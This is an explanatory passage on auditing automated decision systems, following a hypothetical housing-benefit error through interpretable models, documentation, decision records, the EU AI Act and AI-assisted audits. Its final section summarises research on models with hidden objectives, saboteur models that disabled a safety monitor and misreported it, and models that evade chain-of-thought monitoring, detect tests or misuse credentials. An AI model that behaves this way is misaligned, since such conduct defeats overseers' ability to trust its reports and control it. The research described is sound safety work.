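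None of these studies asked anyone to find a fault. The apartment experiments did, and seeing the model's formula didn't help people correct its bad estimates. But those people were judging single estimates, whereas an auditor looks for rules that make no sense. She can read 46 conditions in full, but realistically not 12,800. Being able to read the whole model probably helps her find faults, but to find out, somebody would have to plant errors in small and large models and count how many of them auditors catch, as researchers did with the rules for satellite batteries in the 1990s.

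### Checking a model again after an update

An audit applies to the model as it was when the auditor examined it. If the agency retrains the model on new claims, the auditor may have to start again, even if the new model behaves much like the old one. Krishnamoorthy trained models on fifteen overlapping samples of the breast cancer data and found 733 pairs of rules that picked out nearly the same patients using different measurements. One rule might use a tumour's radius where another used its perimeter. An auditor who had approved the first would have to check the second too.

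Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, point out that organisations may keep using outdated models because they can't afford another audit. They propose choosing the new tree that has the lowest value of

number of errors + α × number of nodes + β × number of changed nodes

Each node in the tree is either a condition or a leaf. The program's formula resembles the one behind CORELS, with an added penalty for changes. Starting from the top of the old tree, the program decides at each condition whether to keep it or grow a new branch in its place. If it replaces a condition, every node below counts as changed, because those nodes now apply to different people.

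Simmons and colleagues suggest setting α to 5 and β to 1. Replacing a leaf with a condition and two new leaves then adds two nodes to the tree, for a penalty of 10, and counts as three changed nodes, for a penalty of 3. The change is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 13 errors in the training data.

In tests on six datasets, these trees stayed closer to their predecessors than fully retrained trees did, and were less accurate by a fraction of a percentage point. With β set to zero, the program still kept old branches when replacing them brought no benefit, usually without losing accuracy. The tests covered only single decision trees and involved no human auditors. The idea would be harder to apply to Krishnamoorthy's models, because the final regression can change every weight even if all the trees stay the same.

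Additive models offer another way to limit changes. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes how experts can correct one curve in an EBM without retraining the rest. If the housing agency found an implausible dip in the curve for rent, it could smooth out the dip and ask the auditor to check only that curve.

Checking only the changes to the rules is risky, however. The change in the tax data altered no rule, so the agency would have found nothing to audit by comparing the old and new versions. It would also need to check whether each unchanged rule still applied to roughly the same applicants.

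### Where small models run out

Some tasks may need more interactions than a readable model can hold, but for data in tables the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. On the 24 real datasets in Krishnamoorthy's earlier paper, LightGBM had an average AUC of 0.909, compared with about 0.90 for the three compact methods, which means the compact methods ranked roughly one more pair in a hundred wrongly. On an artificial dataset that depended on a pattern across groups of three inputs, every model, including both boosted ensembles, did little better than guessing.

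Models built to be small can still get long when there are many inputs. On recordings of brain activity with 178 features, Krishnamoorthy's method needed 442 model inspection units. Good small models can also take considerable effort to build. Rudin concedes that many organisations have no analysts trained to do this, and that finding the best small model is computationally hard in the worst case. However, CORELS found the best list for the Broward County data in under a minute.

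Images are a harder case, because a rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader. Rudin accepts that short rule sets don't work for images and proposes a different kind of readable model, a neural network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a particular sparrow, and adds up the similarities to decide on a species. She reports that such networks were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. A reader can see which parts the network matched, but a large network still calculates how similar they are, and nobody can check that calculation by reading it. Short rules also work poorly for free text, because the meaning of a sentence in an applicant's letter rarely depends on a few words that a rule could list.

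A readable model may also depend on parts that aren't readable. The housing agency could replace its 200 trees with a five-item score and still get one item from the cloud service that misreads payslips. Fewer inputs do mean fewer places for such errors to enter, as Rudin's figures on typing mistakes suggest. With only five items on her screen, the caseworker could see at once that the income difference had stopped the restaurant worker's payment, but she couldn't see that the figure was wrong.

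## Documentation and decision records

To find out that the income difference was wrong, the caseworker would have to know where the figure came from. Documentation about the system might help her, since it describes what the system is for, what data its developers used and how well it performed in tests. A decision record would probably help more, because it stores the data, versions, rules and human actions behind one decision. An agency can write the documentation before it decides any cases, but it has to save the record as it makes the decision, because the details may be gone a week later.

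### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

A datasheet describes a dataset by answering a set of questions. Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) and grouped the questions under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. They recommend reading all the questions before collecting any data, while the plan can still be changed. *A Capability Maturity Model for Urban Dataset Meta-data* (2024) reprints the questions, which include whether the dataset is only a sample and, if so, how its creators checked that the sample is representative, and whether the dataset relies on outside resources.

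Suppose the housing agency fills in a datasheet for the claims it uses to train its risk model. If it described the sample honestly, it would disclose that caseworkers had checked seasonal workers' claims far more often than other people's, as in the earlier feedback loop. It would also list the tax authority's figures as an outside resource. But a datasheet describes the data as it was when the agency filled it in, and the tax authority may change its figures the following month.

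*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2018) proposed the model card, a document that describes a trained model. The card lists the model's developer, date, version and type, its intended uses and the uses it is unsuitable for. It then gives test results, ideally for different groups and conditions, along with the test data and decision thresholds. The housing agency's card could show that the model wrongly flags seasonal workers more often than other people, if the developers thought to test seasonal workers separately. The card would probably leave out the matching program that calculates one of the model's inputs and the fraud team that reads the model's scores.

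A system card covers the software and people around a model as well as the model itself. System cards have no standard format. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish them for their major models, mainly to report tests of abilities, risks and safeguards. Others use the term for a kind of scorecard. *AI Data Development* (2025) describes one that gives a dataset one point for a clearly stated purpose, zero for a vague one and minus one if the purpose is missing.

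| Document | Dependencies it can show | Dependencies it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | outside sources of the data, and how people selected the cases | later changes in the data that reaches the running system |
| Model card | the data behind the model's training and tests | programs that prepare the inputs, and rules that use the score |
| System card | known links between models, rules and people | links that its writers don't know about |

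A system card could in principle describe the whole path from the tax data to the stopped payment. But the housing office can't list the fraud team as a user of its scores if nobody has told it that the fraud team reads them.

### Reviewability

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) base their approach on English administrative law. A court reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the official reached it properly, not whether it was the best decision. For example, the official must consider all the relevant facts and no irrelevant ones. A reviewer can check this for an automated decision too, mostly without understanding the model, by looking at which data went in and what the caseworker relied on.

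Cobbe and colleagues call a system reviewable if the people responsible for it keep the records needed to review it. They divide a system's life into four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation.

During commissioning, managers define the problem, assess the likely impact and buy what they need. They should record why they want the system, what it will replace, which risks they expect and what they have agreed with suppliers, including any right to audit them. At the housing office, the records would include the minutes of the meeting that approved the risk score. Such records could contain the answers to Kroll's questions.

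Model building consists of collecting and cleaning the data, then training and testing the model. Datasheets and model cards belong to this stage, but Cobbe and colleagues also want developers to write down their own choices, such as using school grades as a stand-in for a student's success. The housing model is supposed to predict errors in claims, but it also uses a stand-in, the errors that caseworkers found, because those are the only ones the agency knows about.

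Developers should also record which definition of fairness they chose. Critics of COMPAS looked at the defendants who committed no further offence, and pointed out that the tool had given a medium or high risk rating to Black defendants over twice as often as to white ones. Its developers replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice a model can't satisfy both definitions, so a reviewer needs to know which one the developers chose.

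The decision-making stage covers how the agency runs the system, how it reaches each decision and what happens next. The agency should save the inputs and outputs, the versions of the programs, what the caseworker saw and did, and the steps that followed. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happened, because daily practice often differs from the manual.

Records of the investigation stage show who audited the system, what they found, what the agency changed as a result and what it told outsiders. They can prevent new faults. For example, if an analyst had recorded why they added a second model to correct seasonal workers' scores, the housing office's staff would have known when to switch that model off.

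Cobbe and colleagues warn against recording everything. Storage is expensive, reviewers can't find what matters among too many entries, and detailed files about vulnerable people may attract the interest of the police or surveillance agencies. They want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will use them. They leave each agency to work out what this means in its own case, and the framework has not yet been trialled.

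### A record of one decision

Suppose the housing agency saved the following when it stopped the restaurant worker's payment:

| Step | Stored information |
|---|---|
| Application | declared income of €1,100 for January |
| Tax data | €18,000; period: one year; file format 2, in use since 19 January |
| Matching program, version 3.1 | 18,000 / 12 = 1,500; income difference 26.7% |
| Risk model, version 7 | all input values; score 76 |
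| Rule base, version 212 | hold-payment rule: score above 70 and difference above 10% |
| Caseworker 31 | opened the file at 14:02, confirmed the hold at 14:04, no comment |
| Effect | letter on 5 February, no payment from 6 February |

A reviewer can see from the tax data and the calculation below it that the program compared the figure for one quiet month with a twelfth of the figure for a whole year. She asks the tax authority for the January figure, which is €1,110, so the true difference is 0.9%. She reruns version 7 of the model with this figure and gets a score of 61. Neither condition of the hold-payment rule now applies. She can then search for every other hold that involved file format 2, and the agency can restore those payments too.

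All this depends on the agency having stored the original tax figure and the period it covers. The matching program in the example keeps only the difference. If the record started with that difference, it would contain a difference of 26.7%, a score of 76 and a rule applied as written, and the reviewer would find nothing wrong.

Even the full record would not reveal a fault in the training data. Suppose the tax figures were correct, and the score was too high because caseworkers had mostly checked the claims of seasonal workers. The reviewer would get 76 every time she reran the model. However, she can see from the record that the model is version 7, and the datasheet for that version's training data should describe how the agency chose the claims to check. An agency needs the record as well as the datasheet, because the datasheet could not have revealed the division by twelve.

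The record is also weak evidence of how carefully the caseworker reviewed the claim. Two minutes is a short time, but she may already have known the file.

Reconstructing a decision is easier than explaining it. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *A governance framework for algorithmic accountability and transparency* (2019) notes that a complete set of steps may let someone reproduce a result from the same inputs even when experts can't explain it satisfactorily. A reviewer can therefore restore a payment even though she may never understand why a model's 200 trees add up to a score of 76.

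### Following data from one component to the next

The agency can only save data that passes through its own programs. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposes tracking data along the whole chain of components, including those of other organisations. The provenance of data is the history of where it came from, what people and programs did to it and where it went. Manufacturers track parts through their supply chains in a similar way.

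An investigator could trace such a history back from the stopped payment to the tax file, or forward from the tax file to every score, hold and home visit that it influenced. The forward search might lead her to the fraud team that reads the housing office's log.

Whether the history includes the fraud team depends on how the software captures it. With disclosed capture, programmers decide what each application should save. The records stay short, but they leave out anything nobody thought to include, such as the fraud team. With observed capture, the operating system or another shared platform records every flow of data between programs, whether or not their programmers know about it. That would include the fraud team as long as it uses the same platform, but the records can become enormous. Neither method can capture why a caseworker agreed with a recommendation, so people would have to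 add some entries by hand. Singh and colleagues expect most systems to need a combination.

They also suggest using the history while the system is running. A program could refuse to score an application if its data came from a noticeably different source than the training data. Such a check on the tax files might have stopped the first yearly figure before anyone lost a payment.

The main difficulty is trust between organisations. A firm may not want to keep records that could later prove it responsible for harm, although good records can also clear it. The firms also need a common format, such as the web standard PROV, and a way to detect tampering. Singh and colleagues argue for provenance and list what it would require, but they did not build a system and use it to investigate a failure.

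### An audit before launch

Documents are more likely to exist if somebody asks for them while the developers are still at work. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, describe an internal audit that a separate team of employees carries out before a product's launch. It has five stages, each with its own documents:

1. Scoping. The product team provides its requirements and the ethical principles it has to meet. The auditors review the intended use and assess its likely effects on people and society.
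2. Mapping. The auditors list who worked on what, draw up an overview of the system, study its history and interview the engineers. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering in which people go through the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each.
3. Artifact collection. The auditors gather the datasheets, model cards and design documents, and check for gaps. If a document is missing, they may be able to make the product team write it, or they write it themselves.
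4. Testing. The auditors test the product for the risks that seemed most serious.
5. Reflection. They compare the results with the principles from the scoping stage and work out with the product team how to reduce the risks. The company may also decide to abandon the product.

One of the paper's invented examples is a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. While mapping the system, the auditors realise that it may fail for autistic people and for people from cultures where smiling in photographs is less common. The datasheet for the training images shows that about 78% of the people in them are 45 or younger, so the auditors would also have reason to test the booth on older customers.

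The interviews are especially useful for finding dependencies. Raji and colleagues note that several teams can each make a sensible decision and still cause a failure together. An engineer who maintains the matching program might mention that it relies on monthly tax figures, even if no document records this.

Internal auditors can examine training data and unfinished models that outsiders rarely see. But they work for the company whose product they judge, and if managers ignore their findings, the public may never hear of the problems they found. Raji and colleagues see internal audits as a supplement to outside ones, which could use the same documents. Their examples are hypothetical, so they can't show how often the process would catch a real fault. An audit before launch would also come too early to catch the change in the tax data. Raji and colleagues point to makers of medical devices,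 who must keep a history of each design and update its risk assessment as they discover new hazards.

### What developers and agencies write down

Most of the evidence on documentation comes from models that developers share publicly. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish a model. In October 2022 it had 74,970 models, of which 32,111, or about 43%, had a model card. These models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The researchers used keywords to check which sections the cards contained:

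| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model, and much less often how well it worked or where it failed. The share of model cards with a section on limitations or evaluation was falling. Keywords can't show whether a section is accurate, and many models on the site are small experiments that nobody would use to make decisions about benefits.

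Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gaps. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, spent about 40 minutes per model writing detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none. Weekly downloads rose by 29% for a group of 16 of these models but did not clearly change for the other 26, so developers can't count on better cards to increase downloads.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), a more recent and much smaller study, found fuller cards on the same site. More than 90 of the 100 cards it checked covered the model's structure, performance measures and the computing power the model needs, but only about 20 covered how to interpret the model. The two studies used different samples and categories, so the comparison doesn't prove that developers have improved their documentation.

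Large companies have been disclosing less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, partly because the team added new indicators and made several others stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). But only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% the year before. Some also withheld the kinds of information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

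The companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how the models are used and what effects they have. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from memorization. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, which suggests that companies could disclose far more if they wanted to.

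A legal duty to publish documentation has not always been enough to make developers publish it. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, found five published summaries, four of which they judged good enough, including some by small open-source teams. As of March 2026, they had found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

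It can be hard to establish whether a public agency uses an automated system at all. In January 2026, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) published *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review of the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions. Four agencies disclosed in their official publication scheme that they automate decisions, but did not clearly explain how. Nine mentioned the subject without confirming that they automate decisions, and ten did not mention it. The review found no agency with a published policy on automated decisions.

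Some of the 19 agencies that had permission to automate but disclosed nothing may not be using automation. The reviewers did not ask the agencies, but they searched news articles and reports and found signs of automation at two of the 19. The number of agencies with undisclosed systems could therefore be anywhere from two to 19. People who don't know that a program helped decide their case are unlikely to ask for its records.

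### Articles 11 and 12 of the AI Act

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on sale or into use, and to keep it up to date. The authorities must be able to judge from it whether the system complies with the Act. Annex IV lists what it has to contain, and small companies may provide this in a simplified form. The main items are:

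- the system's purpose and version, and how it interacts with software or hardware that is not part of it
- the developers' methods, design choices and assumptions, including any use of other firms' pre-trained models
- the architecture, with an explanation of how the software components feed into each other
- datasheets on the training data, with its origin and how developers selected, labelled and cleaned it
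- test procedures and results, with dated and signed reports
- the human oversight that the system needs, its limits, its accuracy for particular groups and its foreseeable risks
- changes over the system's lifetime, and the plan for monitoring it in use

The annex requires much more than an ordinary model card contains, especially a description of how components feed into each other. Documentation for the risk model should therefore mention that the model depends on the matching program.

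Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes and monitor the system in use. The article sets out minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who checked the result. The provider of a benefit system has to work out what to log. Logging only times and scores might be enough to comply, but it would not have exposed the division by twelve.

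The Act may not require logs for the matching program, because one of the Act's recitals excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a number by twelve is such a rule.

These duties begin on the same date as those in Article 14. Providers must then keep the documentation for ten years, but the logs only for a suitable period of at least six months. Organisations that use the system must also keep the logs they hold for at least six months.

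### The risk of empty paperwork

Critics of such requirements fear that people will fill in the forms without looking harder at the system. Some evidence supports this. Among the 100 most downloaded models that Liang and colleagues examined, 89% of the sections on limitations contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer more than it informs the reader. The scorecard in *AI Data Development* gives a point for a clearly stated purpose, which a developer can write without checking that the data suits it.

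Automatically generated text can still be informative. Software generated about 85% of the sections on environmental impact, and a program that measures emissions during training may well be more reliable than a developer's guess.

Gebru and colleagues did not intend their questions as a checklist. Raji and colleagues use checklists but advise against yes-or-no questions. They would ask engineers to describe how they assessed a risk, which is harder to do without having made the assessment but also takes more work. When the OAIC revised its guidelines after the January review, Australia's Department of Education agreed that transparency matters but asked that any extra administrative burden be appropriate and well targeted.

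Even with better questions, a document written before the launch can list only the risks that somebody foresaw. Nobody at the housing agency expected the tax authority to change its figures. Decision records are more useful here because the agency doesn't have to foresee the fault. If it routinely stores each original figure with its source and period, an investigator can reconstruct the failure afterwards.

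Someone still has to decide in advance what to store, and a record that leaves out the original tax figure is no help. Observed capture makes such gaps less likely but produces much larger files. Someone also has to open the records, which may not happen until an applicant complains.

Older records may be gone by the time anyone notices an error. If a faulty tax comparison goes unnoticed for a year and the agency deletes its logs after six months, it can identify the people whose payments it wrongly stopped in the last six months, but not those who lost theirs earlier.

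## Using AI to audit AI

A housing office that handles 100,000 applications a year will never have enough staff to read every decision record. A language model could read them all, along with the 800 rules, the logs and the datasheets. Anthropic gives a similar reason for having AI agents audit its own models, which can behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand.

The office would then need to know how far to trust the auditing tool, because a report of no faults could mean either that the system has none or that the tool missed them. The office can test the tool on cases with known answers. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built an AI monitor to detect models that cheat in tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, to estimate how many it missed. The institute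 still treats the monitor's counts as a minimum.

This works only for kinds of fault that people have already found. For other kinds, researchers can plant a fault themselves, as they did in the 1990s with the rules for satellite batteries. Most recent experiments like this are on language models, and many come from the companies that make those models.

### A model with a secret objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was to do whatever the automated graders in its training would reward, including things they would reward only because of a flaw. Four teams who knew nothing about this then investigated the model. Three teams, which had access to the model's weights and training data, found the objective. The fourth, which could only converse with the model,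 did not.

The result suggests that access matters, but four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill. No one can repeat the experiment with the same people, because they now know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published a few months later, adds that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics.

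### Tracing what happens inside a model

Some of the teams looked for the objective in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces as it processes text. A single number usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so an auditor learns very little from reading the numbers one by one. To get around this, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. They infer what each feature represents from the texts that activate it most. An auditor can then enter a prompt and see which features are active.

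Circuit tracing also estimates how the features affect one another. Researchers replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from features, run a prompt through it, and draw a graph of the features that led to the next word. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked one of Anthropic's models for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph had features for Texas between those for Dallas and the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

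Lindsey and colleagues said that tracing gave them satisfying insight, by their own judgment, for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic also said the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. Whatever the substitute can't reproduce appears in the graph as an unlabeled error term. The graph also doesn't show why the attention heads draw on particular earlier words.

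People needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a housing file may contain thousands of words. A traced circuit also guarantees less than the sufficient reasons that solvers find for tree ensembles, because it describes one prompt and may not apply to the next.

### Agents that investigate and report

An auditing agent is a language model that chooses its own next step. It receives a target model, a set of tools and an instruction to look for problems, and it returns a report. Unlike a human team, it can play the same auditing game hundreds of times without remembering the answer. Anthropic tested three such agents on models with planted behaviours:

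| Agent | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, single run | find the secret objective in the model from the 2025 game | 13% |
| Investigator, many runs combined | the same | 42% |
| Evaluation builder | write a test that separates models with a given behaviour from models without it | 88% |
| Red-teaming agent | find unspecified behaviours through many conversations | 7 of 10 behaviours |

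The investigator could chat with the model, search its training data and look at its features. The last two abilities were crucial to the investigator's success, and an outsider with black-box access would have neither.

Single runs often failed because the agent stuck to an early hypothesis. Combining runs helped, but less than one might expect. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would have a 43% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁴), and Anthropic combined many. Either the runs tended to make the same mistakes, or the combining step discarded some correct findings.

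The other success rates also need context, because the evaluation builder was told which behaviour to look for, and the red-teaming agent found its seven behaviours by producing many suspicious transcripts that a person then had to review. A reader noted under the post that the agents missed two of the more dangerous behaviours, deliberately poor research and code that hard-wires the expected test results. Anthropic warns that it developed the investigator on the same game it used for the test, so 42% may be too high for other models.

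### Fifty-six models that don't confess

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of targets from Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. They used two methods to plant each behaviour (example conversations, or invented documents that describe it) and two to train the model not to admit it, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

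Before the second stage, models trained on documents confessed about 51% of the time when asked, and models trained on conversations about 9%. After the stronger form of training against confession, those rates fell to about 2% and 1%. Simply asking a model what is wrong with it is therefore a poor test.

An auditing agent then investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 896 audits per set. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded about 37% of the time. The two best sets of tools raised this to more than 50%, and neither needed access to the model's internals. In both, a second language model wrote varied prompts for the audited model and returned all the answers to the agent.

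Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in nearly every answer. One of the hardest behaviours to find was in a model that gave only enthusiastic feedback to people from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The agent found it by getting the model to generate user messages, which supplied the rare input that an outside tester would have had to guess. In some of these messages, the user said they worked at Anthropic, and when the agent sent them back, the model responded with effusive praise.

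Tools that read the model's internals gave mixed results. The best of them was the activation oracle, which Anthropic describes as a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about activations. Among models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the agent did better with the oracle than without it on 8 of the 14 behaviours. With the oracle, the agent identified the opposition to AI regulation in 88% of audits, compared with none when it could only converse. But some of the oracle's answers were too vague to be useful, and the prompt-writing tools did better across all 56 models.

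Casper and colleagues argued that rigorous audits need white-box access. *AuditBench* is consistent with this but shows that access is not enough if the auditor can't use it. When Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without the auditing agent, the output often contained the answer, yet the agent still failed in its own audits. It would try a good tool five or ten times and go back to chatting, follow a false lead, or see the planted behaviour and dismiss it as an ordinary quirk. People in the apartment experiments also made poor use of the formula in front of them.

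The benchmark is a weak measure of false alarms. The agent could submit up to ten guesses per audit and succeeded if one of them was right, so a success may include as many as nine false accusations. Every model in the set has a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would accuse a model without one.

### Three saboteurs and two innocent models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues did include innocent models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They made five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide it. An auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. A human researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to examine the results.

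The researcher classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each innocent model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It replaced the monitor's lists of warning signs with empty ones and reported that the service was working again.

Without the researcher, the agent would have exposed only one saboteur. It almost always flagged the sabotage when summarizing individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of those summaries into one report. The average scores didn't help either, because all five models also misbehaved in more ordinary ways. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

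A housing office could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 decision records and correctly marks 300 as doubtful because of the tax figures. If it tells the manager only that 0.3% of the decisions are doubtful, the manager will probably be pleased. Someone has to open the 300 marked records, because they are more useful than the percentage.

One of the innocent models gave a clearly misleading report when it acted as a monitor, so the researcher didn't rule out sabotage. This is what a false alarm might look like, and in a real audit he would have had to follow it up. Treutlein and colleagues also chose an easy case, since their saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions outright.

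### Reading a model's written reasoning

Those statements appeared in the models' chain of thought, the text that many language models write before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and a record of the model's actions, and flag anything suspicious. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this setup as typical. This kind of monitoring needs no dictionary of features, and a person can check what the monitor flagged.

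Written reasoning can reveal things that a model's other output conceals. In one set of tests, UK AISI looked at cases in which a model had reasoned about sabotage and then continued with it. Claude Mythos Preview presented its work as harmless in 65% of these cases, which would have misled anyone who read only the finished work. The rate for two other Claude models was 5% to 8%, and the institute doesn't know what causes the difference.

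The method fails if the model doesn't write down the reasoning that matters. To estimate how much a model can do without writing, the institute had models answer mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40. None of that work would appear in the reasoning a monitor reads.

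Recent models are also better at leaving out specified content when researchers tell them to, though they still have difficulty doing so consistently over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored.

OpenAI expects the problem to grow. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better basic training and some changes in architecture improve what models can do without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text from other models can both give models more control over what they write. The ability to work without written reasoning and the ability to control what is written are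 imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. But the UK institute's own tests also suggest that the problem is growing, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some of the properties that monitors rely on are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

Complete and honest reasoning can still leave out a fault that occurred earlier in the system. Suppose the housing office replaced its caseworker with a language model, which wrote, "Declared income is 26.7% below the tax record and the score is 76, so the hold is correct." This would be a true account of how the model reached its decision, and a monitor would find nothing wrong with it, because the mistaken division by twelve happened two stages earlier.

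### When a model recognises a test

Auditors also read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it has noticed the audit. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI models, calls this a primary method. In 96% of cases in the UK institute's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without concluding that it is being evaluated, and it might then behave exactly as it would have anyway.

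Anthropic tried to measure whether the model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of audits of the same model, and a judge scored each one. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the judge linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the model would behave better or worse in real use.

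One of the saboteur models that Treutlein and colleagues trained received an unauthorised order to release another AI model. It refused, writing in its reasoning that if this was a test, refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the saboteur's favour.

Anthropic has some experimental evidence that a model's awareness of being tested can improve its results. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a report in which the company's researchers suppressed an internal pattern associated with testing. The model then misbehaved moderately more often, while suppressing random patterns had a much smaller effect.

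OpenAI found the opposite in a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test runs, depending on the model, and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

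The models' behavior depended heavily on what they thought the test was about. They respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because ignoring the warning then looked like the right answer. The overall rate was 46.1%. Hsu and Arnesen could only roughly match test cases with real ones, and their sample of six models is small.

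These findings give more reason to doubt a clean result than a bad one. If an auditing agent catches a model using someone else's password, the model is capable of doing that, whether or not it detected the test. A clean result may show only how the model behaves when it detects a test.

A clean test result can become much weaker evidence when the system being audited recognises the test. In Kaur's example of a well-chosen test, bad systems fail 90% of the time and acceptable ones 10%, so a clean result favours the acceptable system by 9 to 1. If the bad system is a language model that recognises the test 80% of the time and then always behaves well, it passes those 80% of tests and a tenth of the rest, or 82% in total. The acceptable system still passes 90%, so a clean result now favours it by only 1.1 to 1. Running the test again may not help, because the model may recognise it again for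 the same reason.

Auditors can make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated the work of a research assistant inside an AI company. Models asked to distinguish transcripts of these simulations from transcripts of real use did little better than chance. But the newest models they tested came out before Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seems real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even a test based on a real conversation if the simulated replies from software tools are inconsistent.

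OpenAI reports that models that did better on the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use. An auditor could therefore still use the test to choose between two models, though not to estimate how often either will fail.

The housing agency's 200 decision trees give the same score to the same application whether or not anyone is testing them. The agency would lose this advantage if it replaced them with a language model to gain flexibility.

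### Errors that the auditor shares

The strongest argument for auditing agents is how much they can cover. At OpenAI, agents change a task, watch how the model being audited responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and invented records to replace lost ones without telling the user. Some of these failures may be too rare to appear in ordinary use, and a human team with the same ideas would make far fewer attempts.

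But repeated attempts by one auditor are not independent. If the auditing agent and its target learned from similar data, they may have learned the same mistakes, and the agent could accept the same wrong answer every time. Treutlein and colleagues used one of the innocent models to grade all five for signs of sabotage. They had made the other four by training that model further, so it may well have graded some of their shared bad habits as normal.

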